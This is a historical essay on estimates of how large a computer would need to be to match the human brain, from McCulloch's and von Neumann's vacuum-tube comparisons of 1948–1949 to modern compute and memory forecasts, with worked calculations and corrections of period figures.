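# How large a computer would match the human brain: estimates from the vacuum tube to the wristwatch

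## How the size of an artificial brain is estimated

Since the 1940s, scientists and popular writers have tried to estimate how large a machine would have to be to do what a human brain does. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote in *The brain computing machine* (1949) that a large building could not house a vacuum-tube computer with as many switches as a man has nerve cells. By the 2000s, popular accounts had reduced the machine to the size of a wristwatch. Hardware had shrunk enormously, but writers had also changed what they counted in the brain and how far into the future they looked, so a size estimate means little unless the reader knows those choices.

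The estimates range so widely that it helps to compare them with familiar objects. The volumes below are rounded, and the watch is treated as a disc 4 centimetres across and 1 centimetre thick. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's volume as about 1,350 cubic centimetres, and the textbook chapter *The Brain and the Computer* gives 1,500, a difference too small to matter here.

| Object | Volume in cubic metres | Compared with a brain |
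|---|---|---|
| Wristwatch | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about a hundredth |
| Human brain | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 |
| Empire State Building | 1.0 × 10⁶ | nearly 800 million |
| Moon | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Earth | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²³ |

10⁶ is a one followed by six zeros, and 10⁻³ is a thousandth. The watch and the Earth differ by a factor of about 10²⁶.

### The parts of a brain and the parts of a machine

A neuron, or nerve cell, has branches that collect signals from other cells. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a brief pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The far end of the axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect, the synaptic weight, changes with the history of activity in the two cells.

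Writers of the 1940s and 1950s put the number of neurons at about 10 billion (10¹⁰), the figure that the mathematician I. J. Good (1959) still gave for the whole brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces estimates from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 and then to a round 100 billion, which nobody seems to have measured. The 86 billion now in most textbooks comes from four male brains. Adding a later study of five female brains, Goriely concludes that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

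The uncertainty in the neuron count has little effect on the estimated size of the machine, since going from 10 billion neurons to 86 billion changes the estimate by less than a factor of ten. Counting synapses instead changes it far more, because each neuron has thousands of them. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the total for the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

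On the machine's side, the vacuum tube came first. In this airless glass bulb, a hot electrode gives off electrons and a wire grid controls how many of them reach a plate. The transistor does the same job in a piece of semiconductor. It needs no heater, so it takes up less room and gives off less heat. An integrated circuit puts many transistors and their wiring on one chip. Such circuits had appeared by the mid-1960s (Bell and Gray, *Revolution Yet to Happen*, 1997). A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1, and a decimal digit carries a little over three bits.

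In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann explained why a vacuum tube can be compared with a neuron. Both are what he called switching organs. In each, a stimulus sets off a response whose energy comes from a separate supply, so one response is strong enough to trigger several more. Von Neumann knew that this was a simplification, because a neuron responds by degrees below its threshold and much of the body's signalling goes through chemicals in the blood. He set these facts aside to keep the discussion simple. Anyone who replaces each neuron with one switch makes the same simplification.

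### Two ways to reach a volume

The older method, the component count, gives each neuron or synapse its own part in the machine and adds up the parts:

> volume = number of parts × volume per part

The volume each part takes up in a working machine includes its socket, its wiring and space for cooling air, so an estimate based on the bare part is too small. Engineers often quote the inverse, packing density, which is the number of working parts in a given volume.

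The operation count starts from work done per second:

> volume = (operations a second in the brain ÷ operations a second in one machine) × volume of that machine

Computer speed is measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a decimal point). In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 computations per second per connection. He compared the result with the speed of a Ricoh neural computer that handled 128 million connections per second. By this estimate, the brain is about 150 million times faster, so multiplying the volume of one Ricoh machine by 150 million gives the size of a computer that would match it.

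The two methods give different sizes even for the same brain and technology. For example, a hypothetical brain has 100,000 neurons, each with 100 synapses and each firing once a second. The only available switch takes up one cubic centimetre, including its wiring. The only available computer contains 5,000 of these switches, takes up 5 litres and does 2 million additions a second. One addition is assumed to represent one spike crossing one synapse.

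| Method | Sum | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Component count, one switch per neuron | 100,000 × 1 cm³ | 100 litres |
| Component count, one switch per synapse | 10 million × 1 cm³ | 10,000 litres |
| Operation count, one spike a second | (10 million ÷ 2 million) × 5 litres | 25 litres |
| Operation count, 100 spikes a second | (1 billion ÷ 2 million) × 5 litres | 2,500 litres |

If neurons fire once a second, counting operations gives the smallest machine, because the neurons are idle most of the time and one fast adder can handle many synapses in turn. If they fire a hundred times as often, the operation count grows a hundredfold while the component counts stay the same, so which method gives the smaller estimate depends on the firing rate.

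The estimate for real tubes and neurons also depends on whether the machine matches the brain's number of components or its amount of switching. Von Neumann estimated that a vacuum tube had about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell, so a machine with one tube per neuron would be somewhat larger than the Empire State Building. He also estimated that a tube was more than a thousand times as fast. A machine that did the same amount of switching as the brain would therefore need only about a million times its volume, roughly that of a small block of flats, provided it could keep every tube busy.

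### Memory, power and cost

The invented computers are also too small to store the invented brain's synaptic weights. Five of them contain 25,000 switches, but there are 10 million weights to store. At eight bits a weight and one switch a bit, storage alone would fill 80,000 litres, far more than the volume in any row of the table. An operation count leaves out storage unless the writer adds a separate memory estimate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the links between processors, ahead of raw speed, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

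The memory estimate has the same form as the component count. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a paper on synapse storage, multiplies the storage per synapse by the number of synapses. Dividing the result by the capacity of one chip gives the number of chips needed. Even the number of synapses is open to dispute. The paper multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and then halves the product, because each synapse belongs to two cells, while other writers use the whole product.

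In *UPLOAD*, a post to a mailing list, Eugene Leitl (1997) estimated both the memory and the number of operations needed for one human brain. He allowed 50 bits per synapse and rounded up to 10¹⁷ bits, which would fill a hundred million of the best memory chips then in laboratories. Performing the operations would take a trillion PCs, or a single PC spending some 32,000 years on each second of the brain's activity. A slower machine needs less processing power, but it still has to hold all the data.

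Power can be estimated from the same counts, either as the number of parts times the power per part or as operations per second times the energy per operation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, used the second method in reverse. He divided 10 terawatts (10 trillion watts), the physicist Lawrence Krauss's figure for a machine equal to a brain, by the 25 billionths of a joule that an average computer then used per operation. This gave 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. With the 10¹⁶ that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts, the same computers would need 250 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. The brain itself runs on 15 to 25 watts.

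Cost is the number of parts times the price per part, or the number of machines times the price per machine. Here too, McCulloch worked backwards, from a total cost to a price per part. He supposed that it cost a million dollars to produce a man, or a hundredth of a cent for each of 10 billion nerve cells. He saw no hope of engineers matching that price until they could print the working parts of a vacuum tube on plastic.

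### What it means to match a brain

Both formulas need a number for the brain, and that number depends on what the machine is supposed to achieve. The least demanding goal is to have as many parts as the brain. McCulloch remarked that ENIAC, the American tube computer of the 1940s, had no more relays than a flatworm. This is a fair comparison of quantity, but ENIAC computed artillery tables and could not hunt for food as a flatworm does, so an equal number of parts doesn't imply equal abilities.

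A machine can also match the brain by doing the same tasks, however it does them. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and producing working code within an hour. He compares his method to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, though 60,000 might also do. An estimate of this kind therefore gives a size that is sufficient but may not be the smallest. It also assumes that someone can write or train the software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard.

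*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also points out that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a conversion from one kind of process to another.

In the most demanding sense, matching a brain means reproducing the activity of its cells. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word emulation for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which may write in that person's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would have the memory or report that there was none.

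An estimate can be high enough for a computer to perform the same tasks as the brain but too low for it to reproduce the same cell activity. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) proposed 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure was for efficient programs that imitate what large groups of neurons accomplish together, so it is a mistake to quote it as the computing power needed to simulate a brain cell by cell.

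The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends heavily on the level of detail. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives requirements that, in Carlsmith's summary, range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. These figures differ by 28 powers of ten, a wider gap than the difference in size between a wristwatch and the Earth. Few people think a useful model has to follow every molecule, but one that did could require a planet-sized computer, even with very good hardware.

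### Machines of the day and machines to come

McCulloch was writing about tubes that an engineer could buy in 1949. Many later claims rest on hardware that did not yet exist, and they often appear alongside claims about available hardware. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle mentions IBM's TF-1, a large parallel computer then under construction and due to work in 1991. Two sentences later he describes a desktop machine with the abilities of a billion to a trillion people, which would require "a mature nanotechnology" and software that had not yet been written.

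Robert Bradbury, in *Human brain equivalence on a chip by 2005?*, predicted that a filing cabinet of chips would match the human brain within the decade. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and used a forecast that one chip would perform 10¹⁵ by 2010, so a hundred chips would be enough. The chip that its maker planned for 2002 would perform only 400 billion operations a second, which Bradbury's note gives as 4 × 10¹⁴, a misprint for 4 × 10¹¹. At the correct rate, the cabinet would need 250,000 chips. The forecast was also optimistic, since in 2020 Carlsmith listed the V100, a $10,000 processor, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of the rate forecast for 2010.

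Bell and Gray wrote in 1997 that, if trends continued, computers with the brain's processing power and memory could exist by 2047 and be small enough to wear. Such forecasts usually extend Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over fifty years, that makes 25 doublings, a factor of about 33 million. If a computer's volume shrank by the same factor, a machine the size of the Empire State Building would become the size of a small suitcase, even if the estimate of the brain's capacity stayed the same.

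## One vacuum tube for each nerve cell: the estimates of the 1940s and 1950s

In 1948 and 1949, McCulloch and von Neumann compared nerve cells with vacuum tubes. Counting one tube for each nerve cell seemed reasonable because McCulloch had argued for several years that a nerve cell is a kind of switch.

### The nerve cell as a relay

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the fact that a nerve cell either fires completely or doesn't fire at all. They argued that logic, which deals in statements that are true or false, can therefore describe what a network of nerve cells does. Suppose a cell has two inputs, which represent the statements A and B. If the cell needs both pulses at once, it fires only if A and B are both true. If it needs just one, it fires if A or B is true. If input B blocks the cell from firing, the cell can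 represent "A and not B". Piccinini (2004) credits McCulloch and Pitts with the first theory of mind and brain to use the mathematical idea of computation. Alan Turing discussed the brain as a digital machine only later and in passing.

In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, a talk from September 1948, McCulloch asked his audience to think of neurons as telegraph relays, which are switches that one electrical signal operates to control another. He divided time into steps of a thousandth of a second because he doubted that any neuron could keep up more than a thousand pulses a second. In each step a cell either sends a pulse or doesn't, so the state of a whole brain is a list of ten billion yes-or-no values. A tube in a computer also has two working states, so anyone who accepts this description can replace each cell with a tube and estimate the size of the machine by multiplying the size of one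 tube by ten billion.

The theory also gave a reason to ignore most of what goes on inside a cell. A slide rule represents numbers as lengths, so a small error in a length causes an error in the answer. McCulloch told engineers that yes-or-no signals need only about ten percent precision, because every relay sends out a fresh, sharp pulse. A tube could therefore differ from a nerve cell in many ways and still pass on the same message.

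He knew that a nerve cell does more than a simple relay. Whether a large cell sends out a pulse depends on particular combinations among as many as a thousand incoming nerve endings, and he thought engineers would have to devise tubes with several grids to imitate this. By his own account, then, one ordinary tube per cell is a minimum.

### McCulloch's building and his waterfall

McCulloch made his size estimate in early 1949, in a speech to the winter meeting of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers in New York. He said that nerve cells are about as fast as thyratrons (gas-filled switching tubes) and about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes, but use far less energy because they are so small. His tube computer would be too big for a large building and would need Niagara Falls for power and the Niagara River to carry off the heat. ENIAC, which he ranked with the flatworm, had about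 10,000 tubes by his count.

The address gives no calculation to support the building or the waterfall, and its one figure for the brain's power is wrong. McCulloch reasoned that all the energy a brain uses must end up as heat in the blood. About a pint of blood flows through the brain each minute and comes out one degree Fahrenheit warmer, which takes a quarter of a kilocalorie. He converted this to 2.4 watts. But a quarter of a kilocalorie is about 1,050 joules, which over 60 seconds is about 17 watts, seven times his figure. Only the conversion is wrong, since the heat measurement fits the modern range of 15 to 25 watts. He had used the same quarter of a kilocalorie in the 1948 talk without converting it to watts. By 1955 he was calling the brain a "twenty-five-watt computer", a phrase that History of Information's *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain* (2014)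 quotes from an engineers' symposium.

### Why a tube was so much larger than a cell

Von Neumann lectured at the same meeting as McCulloch, the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena in September 1948, and explained where his numbers came from. He said that a vacuum tube has about a billion times the volume of a nerve cell and uses about a billion times the energy. He called both figures typical rather than exact.

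He weighed this against the tube's speed. A tube in a computer could switch about a million times a second. A nerve cell responds in about 1/2000 of a second, but it needs at least 1/200 of a second to recover before it can respond again, so the tube is 5,000 times as fast. Von Neumann thought this overstated the tube's advantage, because engineers almost never ran tubes continuously at that rate. He reduced the figure to 2,000, then rounded it to somewhat over a thousand. The tube therefore does about a thousand times the work of the cell but uses a billion times the resources, which makes it about a million times less efficient.

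He traced the difference in size to the distance over which each device works. In a tube, the grid acts on electrons across a gap of about a millimetre. He took the corresponding distance in a neuron to be the thickness of its membrane, about a thousandth of a millimetre. The tube works on tens of volts and the neuron on tens of millivolts, so the voltage per millimetre is about the same in both. A thousandfold difference in length gives a billionfold difference in volume (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), the ratio he began with.

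The agreement depends on a wrong figure for the thickness of a nerve cell's membrane. The membrane is less than a hundredth of a micron thick, at least a hundred times thinner than von Neumann supposed. With the right thickness, the same reasoning would make the tube more than 10¹⁵ times the volume of the cell, and the two voltages per millimetre would no longer match. His estimate that the tube has a billion times the volume of the cell holds up better when checked directly. A brain of 1.4 litres divided among ten billion neurons gives each one 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres. A billion times that is 140 cubic centimetres, the volume of a small teacup, which is about right for a tube and its socket.

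Von Neumann also argued that tubes could not shrink much further. Their metal parts already stood very close together with only a vacuum between them. Vibration could push two parts into contact, and if they were at different voltages, the current could weld them together permanently. An injured nerve membrane, by contrast, usually repairs itself after a short delay. He concluded that inferior materials kept machines from becoming as small and complicated as living things. His argument was sound for metal electrodes in a vacuum, but it did not apply to a switch made from a solid block. He expected something to replace the tube eventually, though probably not for a few years, and McCulloch was already drawing parallels between nerve cells and the electrodes on transistors.

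### Half a million ENIACs

A working computer is a better basis for the estimate than a tube alone. Von Neumann put ENIAC at about 20,000 switching parts, 30 tons and 150 kilowatts. That works out to 7.5 watts and three pounds per part, and three pounds is about the weight of a whole human brain.

He gave no volume, but ENIAC's cabinets, set end to end, would have made a wall about 30 metres long, 2.4 metres high and 0.9 metres deep, or about 65 cubic metres. The table below multiplies each figure by the number of machines needed. The last column is for a machine in which each tube does the work of a thousand neurons.

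| | ENIAC | One tube per neuron | One tube per 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching parts | 20,000 | 10 billion | 10 million |
| Number of ENIACs | 1 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Weight | 30 tons | 15 million tons | 15,000 tons |
| Power | 150 kilowatts | 75 gigawatts | 75 megawatts |
| Volume of cabinets | 65 m³ | 32 million m³ | 32,000 m³ |

With one tube per neuron, the cabinets alone would fill about thirty Empire State Buildings, with no room for engineers to walk between them. The room that housed IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator (SSEC) shows how much space a machine took up with its aisles included. Von Neumann counted about 20,000 switching parts in the SSEC too, some of them tubes and some electromechanical relays. Radio-Craft (1948) gives the room's dimensions as 40.6 feet by 86.6 feet by 14 feet, or nearly 1,400 cubic metres. Half a million such rooms, enough for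 one switching part per neuron, would fill 700 Empire State Buildings. McCulloch's claim that a large building could not hold the machine was correct but greatly understated the problem.

Later versions of the image tend to keep the waterfall but identify his building as the Empire State Building or the Pentagon. Both are about the right size by von Neumann's ratio for bare tubes, which gives a machine somewhat larger than the Empire State Building. The Pentagon has roughly twice that building's volume. Both are far too small if the tubes are in cabinets.

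McCulloch's comparison with Niagara understated the power as well. The river carries about 5,800 cubic metres of water a second, and the falls are about 50 metres high. If turbines caught all the energy of the falling water, they would deliver a little under 3 gigawatts, more than the power stations of the 1940s got from it. A machine drawing 75 gigawatts would need about 26 such waterfalls.

He was right, however, that the Niagara River could have cooled the machine, even though the falls could not have powered it. The 75 gigawatts of heat would have warmed the river by about 3 degrees Celsius.

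The comparison with Niagara Falls may have come from McCulloch's own slip. His 2.4 watts multiplied by von Neumann's billion is 2.4 gigawatts, close to the power of the whole falls. Neither of his texts contains this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. The correct 17 watts would have given 17 gigawatts, or six Niagaras. That is still less than a quarter of the ENIAC total, because ENIAC's 7.5 watts per part is about four billion times what a neuron uses. Von Neumann offered his ratio only as typical, so a billion was a fair estimate.

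Tube computers did not become more compact as they grew. MITRE, an American engineering organisation, describes the AN/FSQ-7, the air-defence computer of the late 1950s, as the largest computer ever built. Each one had 60,000 tubes, weighed 250 tons and covered 7,500 square feet. At that rate, ten billion tubes would weigh about 42 million tons and cover 116 square kilometres, roughly twice the area of Manhattan. Each site had two of these computers and a supply of 3 megawatts. Even if the two shared the supply equally, that is 25 watts a tube, more than three times ENIAC's figure. The comparison is rough, because the AN/FSQ-7 also contained 175,000 diodes and a much larger memory, but it shows that ENIAC was not an unusually wasteful machine to base the estimate on.

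### Letting each tube stand in for a thousand neurons

McCulloch had already allowed for speed in his 1948 talk. He said that because tubes work a thousand times as fast as neurons, von Neumann could match a human brain with 10 million of them, and that it would take Niagara Falls to supply the current. At ENIAC's power use per tube, 10 million tubes need 75 megawatts, about a fortieth of what the falls could give. In 1949 McCulloch used the same waterfall for a machine a thousand times as large, which would have needed far more power than the falls could supply.

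He also concluded that von Neumann was limited to about a thousandth of the computing capacity of a human brain. This follows from the same allowance of a thousand neurons per tube, which makes 10,000 tubes equivalent to 10 million neurons, a thousandth of the brain's ten billion.

The saving from sharing tubes depends on how the machine stores the state of the neurons that are waiting. A shared tube serves a thousand neurons in turn, for a millionth of a second each. In the meantime the machine has to store whether each waiting neuron has fired, how recently, and which other cells it affects. ENIAC stored numbers in tubes. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), it used ten tubes for each decimal digit, or about three for each bit. Storing one bit for every neuron this way would take 30 billion tubes, three times as many as a machine with one tube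 per neuron.

Other kinds of storage were cheaper. Von Neumann expected the next computers to need only 2,000 to 6,000 switching parts, because their designers were treating memory differently. But cheap storage could be slow. Harvard's Mark III, according to Time's January 1950 cover story *The Thinking Machine*, kept numbers as magnetic dots on spinning aluminium cylinders and read them when the cylinder next came round, a small fraction of a second later. A tube that can switch a million times a second would be idle most of the time.

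The connections cause a similar difficulty. If a neuron has a thousand incoming endings and the tube handles them one at a time, a single decision takes a thousand steps and the speed advantage is lost. Someone would also have to specify the wiring. McCulloch pointed out that von Neumann had to specify exactly which relays connected to which. He cited the mathematician Norbert Wiener's calculation that human chromosomes could hold at most enough information to specify the connections of ten thousand neurons. Most of the brain's wiring must therefore come from chance and experience, so an engineer with ten billion tubes would have had no wiring diagram to follow.

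Breakdowns were another problem. McCulloch understood von Neumann to accept one malfunction every four hours in a machine of a few thousand tubes. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the same rate would produce more than 200 malfunctions a second among ten billion tubes, and one about every four seconds among 10 million. A brain can tolerate faulty cells because it sends much of its information along many parallel paths and acts only when enough of them agree. McCulloch thought it impractical for machines to do the same sum in a hundred parallel paths. Doing so would have required a hundred times as many tubes.

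Von Neumann had no plans for anything on this scale. He thought machines built with the techniques of the day were unlikely to exceed 10,000 switching parts, or perhaps a few times that. He blamed the size and unreliability of the parts, and also the lack of a mathematical theory of automata that took account of how long a calculation runs and how often the machine's parts fail.

### Objections to the comparison

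By von Neumann's account, critics had argued repeatedly and with great force that a neuron is not really a digital device, because it responds by degrees to weak stimulation. He replied that the same is true of a vacuum tube, which responds continuously to its input and behaves as a switch only because engineers operate it that way. He therefore judged a part by how it behaves in normal use. He admitted that this brought in awkward notions of proper use and apparent purpose, and he treated the all-or-none neuron as a working hypothesis.

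This is a good answer to anyone who says that neurons and tubes can't be compared at all, but it is a weaker defence of the size estimate. The smooth part of a tube's response carries no information in a digital computer because engineers designed the computer that way. Nobody designed the neuron, and if its smooth responses do some of the brain's work, one switch per cell is too few. Nobody in 1948 knew enough about nerve cells to say how many more the machine would need.

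The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler raised a more basic doubt in the discussion after McCulloch's talk. He suggested that the brain represents a shape by a continuous pattern of electric current across the cortex, and that separate nerve pulses only set the pattern's boundaries. On that view, an engineer could learn little about the size of the machine from the number of cells. *Machine to copy brain's methods*, a press report, describes a computer at University College London based on the idea that the neuron is more than a switch. Its designer, a Dr Taylor, held that nerve pulses change how well the synapses pass on later messages. The Nuffield Foundation had given a further $100,000 towards the computer, which was due to start work by 1960.

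Many computer builders disliked the comparison for another reason. Howard Aiken, who built Harvard's Mark machines, told The Saturday Evening Post that computers were timesaving tools that "can't think any more than a stone." He conceded to Time that they had the beginnings of every attribute of human thought except imagination, which he could not define. His objection doesn't affect the size estimate, because McCulloch was estimating the size of a machine with as many relays as a brain, whether or not it could think.

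### How the magazines told it

The press was calling calculating machines brains before it had heard of McCulloch's relays. On the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group for the history of computing, a historian quotes an Atlanta newspaper of July 1948 on the "electromechanical brain" at Georgia Tech, a machine for analysing power networks. The historian argues that so few people objected when the electronic computer was presented as a thinking machine because they had long been used to hearing machines called brains.

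McCulloch and Wiener added a part-by-part comparison. In December 1948 Time's *In Man's Image*, a review of Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, described electron tubes as giving yes-or-no answers roughly as neurons do, and man as recreating himself "monstrously magnified". A few weeks later Time reported on McCulloch's speech in New York and described neurons as small electrical relays with built-in power supplies. In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, Berkeley (1949) called the machines giant because of their powers rather than their size. He gave general readers the figure of 10 billion nerves and compared the all-or-none response to the trigger of a gun.

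*The Thinking Machine*, Time's cover story of 23 January 1950, was the most prominent account. History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* describes the cover, which showed the computer as a naval officer above the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Time repeated the two figures behind McCulloch's 10-million-tube machine, that the brain has 10 billion living relays and that vacuum tubes are a thousand times faster. It also reported that some practical computer men deplored his analogies, though they agreed with him that the machines needed better memories. Time attributed to "computermen" in general the claim that brains and machines speak basically the same language, that of binary arithmetic, and omitted von Neumann's warning that he was deliberately simplifying.

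The Saturday Evening Post's article followed in February. It compared the machines with people by their behavior, saying that the machines remembered, chose, corrected their own mistakes and, according to Wiener, had nervous breakdowns. It gave the size of the computers but not how much larger a computer would have to be to match the brain. Visitors to the SSEC, who stood in a room lined with flashing tubes, sometimes said they felt like "a brain with a man inside it".

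### The engineers' symposium of 1955

In March 1955 the Institute of Radio Engineers held a session at its New York convention on designing machines to simulate the behaviour of the human brain. According to History of Information, the panel consisted of McCulloch, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, Otto Schmitt of the University of Minnesota and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The invited questioners included Marvin Minsky, later a founder of artificial intelligence research; John Mauchly, who had helped to design ENIAC; and Walter Pitts, McCulloch's old co-author.

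McCulloch opened by saying that nobody need ask whether such a machine was possible in theory, since nature had supplied a working model. Matching it would take a long time. He described the brain as an engineer might specify a product: three pints, three pounds, 25 watts, 10¹⁰ relays that last a lifetime without replacement, and a very large memory. Leaving out the memory, ENIAC's technology would have needed ten billion times the weight and three billion times the power for the same number of relays.

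The questions from 1948 were still open. The published transcript has sections headed "Analog vs. Digital", "Chemical Action, Too" and "Speed vs. Equipment". Rochester discussed simulating brain action on computers, which does not require a separate tube for every cell because a program can work through the neurons one at a time on a single machine.

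## How memory estimates lead from a building to a planet

McCulloch and von Neumann counted switches and estimated that a machine to match the brain would be the size of a building. A century earlier, the English surgeon Alfred Smee had described a reasoning machine that would have covered London because it had to represent so many ideas.

### Smee's hinged machine

Smee was surgeon to the Bank of England and, according to Conscious Entities (2016), its general scientific adviser. He thought the mind depended on electrical activity in nerve fibres, although nobody yet knew about neurons. In *The process of thought adapted to words and language* (1851), he argued that thought follows fixed principles, so a mechanical device that obeyed similar laws could give results that some people thought only a mind could reach.

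He treated an idea as a set of properties, each either present or absent. An apple, for example, is round and edible but not metallic. One version of his Relational Machine was a large piece of sheet metal with hinges that divided it repeatedly into halves (Ptak 2014, quoting a computer-history website). One half stood for a property's presence and the other for its absence. The user folded the absent halves out of sight until the metal still showing represented a single idea.

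If the machine worked this way, it needed a separate flap for every possible combination of properties. One property takes two flaps, two properties take four, and ten take 1,024. If the smallest flap measured one square centimetre, the sheet for 42 properties would cover 440 square kilometres, compared with about 300 for London in 1851. The flap size is invented, but it makes little difference, because flaps a hundred times as large would cover the city with about seven fewer properties.

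Smee knew the full machine was impossible. By Conscious Entities' account, he expected it to cover London and break under its own mechanical stresses as soon as anyone used it. In the sheet-metal version, the first hinge would run across the city, and closing it would mean lifting half the metal. He also thought the machine would be so slow that people would soon go back to using their brains. He wanted small, partial versions that would illustrate how thought works and expose bad arguments, which he called quibbles. According to History of Information's *Alfred Smee Speculates About a Logic Machine that Might Occupy a Space*, he had no way of building even part of the machine, but Conscious Entities mentions several unfinished prototypes on his workbench.

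A computer covering an area the size of London could still have a smaller volume than McCulloch's building if it were thin enough. A metal sheet one millimetre thick and as large as London contains about 300,000 cubic metres, less than a third of the volume of the Empire State Building.

Smee believed that the number of possible ideas was finite, though too large for anyone to comprehend. Conscious Entities objects that every whole number is a separate idea and that the numbers never end, so no machine could have a place for all of them. A machine that stored only the ideas a person has actually had would avoid this problem. It would also be much smaller, because 42 yes-or-no marks can record any one of the sheet's 4.4 trillion combinations. The memory estimates of the 1940s and 1950s likewise covered only what one person takes in or keeps over a lifetime.

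### How much a brain might store

Even a generous count of switches gives a machine much smaller than a planet. ENIAC's cabinets took up about 3 litres for each switching part. A machine with that much space for each of 10¹⁵ synapses would be a cube 15 kilometres on a side, and nearly seven million of those cubes would fit inside the Moon. Some of the memory estimates are far larger than any count of neurons or synapses.

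In his 1949 address, McCulloch distinguished three kinds of memory. Signals can circulate in closed loops of nerve cells, repeated use can make an action easier, and things seen only once can leave pictures that hardly fade. He compared the pictures to a stack of snapshots, filed in the order the brain took them. Stroud's experiments suggested that the brain could take ten a second, which McCulloch thought would leave about 10¹⁰ over a lifetime. Each snapshot probably contained fewer than a thousand spots, and each spot was either marked or blank, so it held one bit. The total was 10¹³ bits.

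A thousand spots make a very coarse picture, about 32 spots wide and 32 high. McCulloch acknowledged that he had no measurement of how much a person stores in each snapshot. He also considered how a brain could find the right one. Suppose each snapshot were a card with 33 places for a punched hole, and each hole stood for one of a pair of opposites. The pattern of holes could then identify any one of 2³³ snapshots, or nearly 10¹⁰. The same doubling made Smee's sheet so large, but here it saves space because 33 marks on each card replace billions of flaps. McCulloch suspected that the brain used more pairs of opposites, perhaps hundreds, because it was unlikely to have found the best 33.

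McCulloch concluded that the snapshots could not be stored in the wiring, because there were more spots than connections between cells. Later counts found at least ten synapses for every spot, so this objection no longer holds. The closed loops are still too few, because ten billion cells, each either firing or silent, can represent only 10¹⁰ bits at once. McCulloch guessed that each spot took up about as much room as a protein molecule, in a small region deep in the brain that heavy drinking damages.

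McCulloch drew support from the Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had published a theory of memory in Vienna in 1948. McCulloch reports that von Foerster combined theoretical physics with data on how people learn nonsense syllables, and inferred that experience leaves traces as small changes in about 10²¹ protein molecules. A trace could survive only if the brain kept copying it onto new molecules, and proteins were the only molecules then known to copy themselves. Maintaining all the traces would take about a hundredth of a watt.

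These figures can be checked against each other. Von Foerster put the energy of each step at that of one photon of infrared light with a wavelength of 2.8 thousandths of a millimetre. A hundredth of a watt would power about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ such steps a second, so if each step renews one trace, the brain would recopy its entire memory about every two hours. The number of molecules is harder to accept. A typical protein molecule weighs about 50,000 times as much as a hydrogen atom, so 10²¹ of them would weigh some 80 grams, more than half of all the protein in a brain. McCulloch also doesn't say how many traces make up one remembered fact, so counting each trace as a bit, as the volumes below do, probably gives too high a figure. He reported the 10²¹ a few sentences after his own 10¹³ without noting that it was a hundred million times as large.

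The third estimate comes from von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer & the Brain*, a book based on lectures he was preparing when he fell ill. He began with the rate at which nerve cells receive information:

> 14 bits a second × 10¹⁰ nerve cells × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

The 14 bits are the distinct impressions that a standard sensory receptor can take in each second, and the 2 × 10⁹ seconds are a life of sixty years. Von Neumann assumed that every nerve cell in the brain acts as a receptor. He also assumed that the brain never erases an impression, even one that has left the centre of attention. He thought there was some evidence for this, and he called the result a rough estimate.

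The assumption about receptors inflates von Neumann's total more than the assumption about forgetting does. If a brain kept only one day's input at von Neumann's rate and then erased it, it would still need 1.2 × 10¹⁶ bits, over a thousand times McCulloch's figure for a whole life. Most nerve cells receive signals from other nerve cells, so counting the input to every cell counts the same information many times. The two optic nerves, which carry everything a person sees, have only about two million fibres between them. At 14 bits a second each, these fibres would deliver 5.6 × 10¹⁶ bits in sixty years, one five-thousandth of von Neumann's total.

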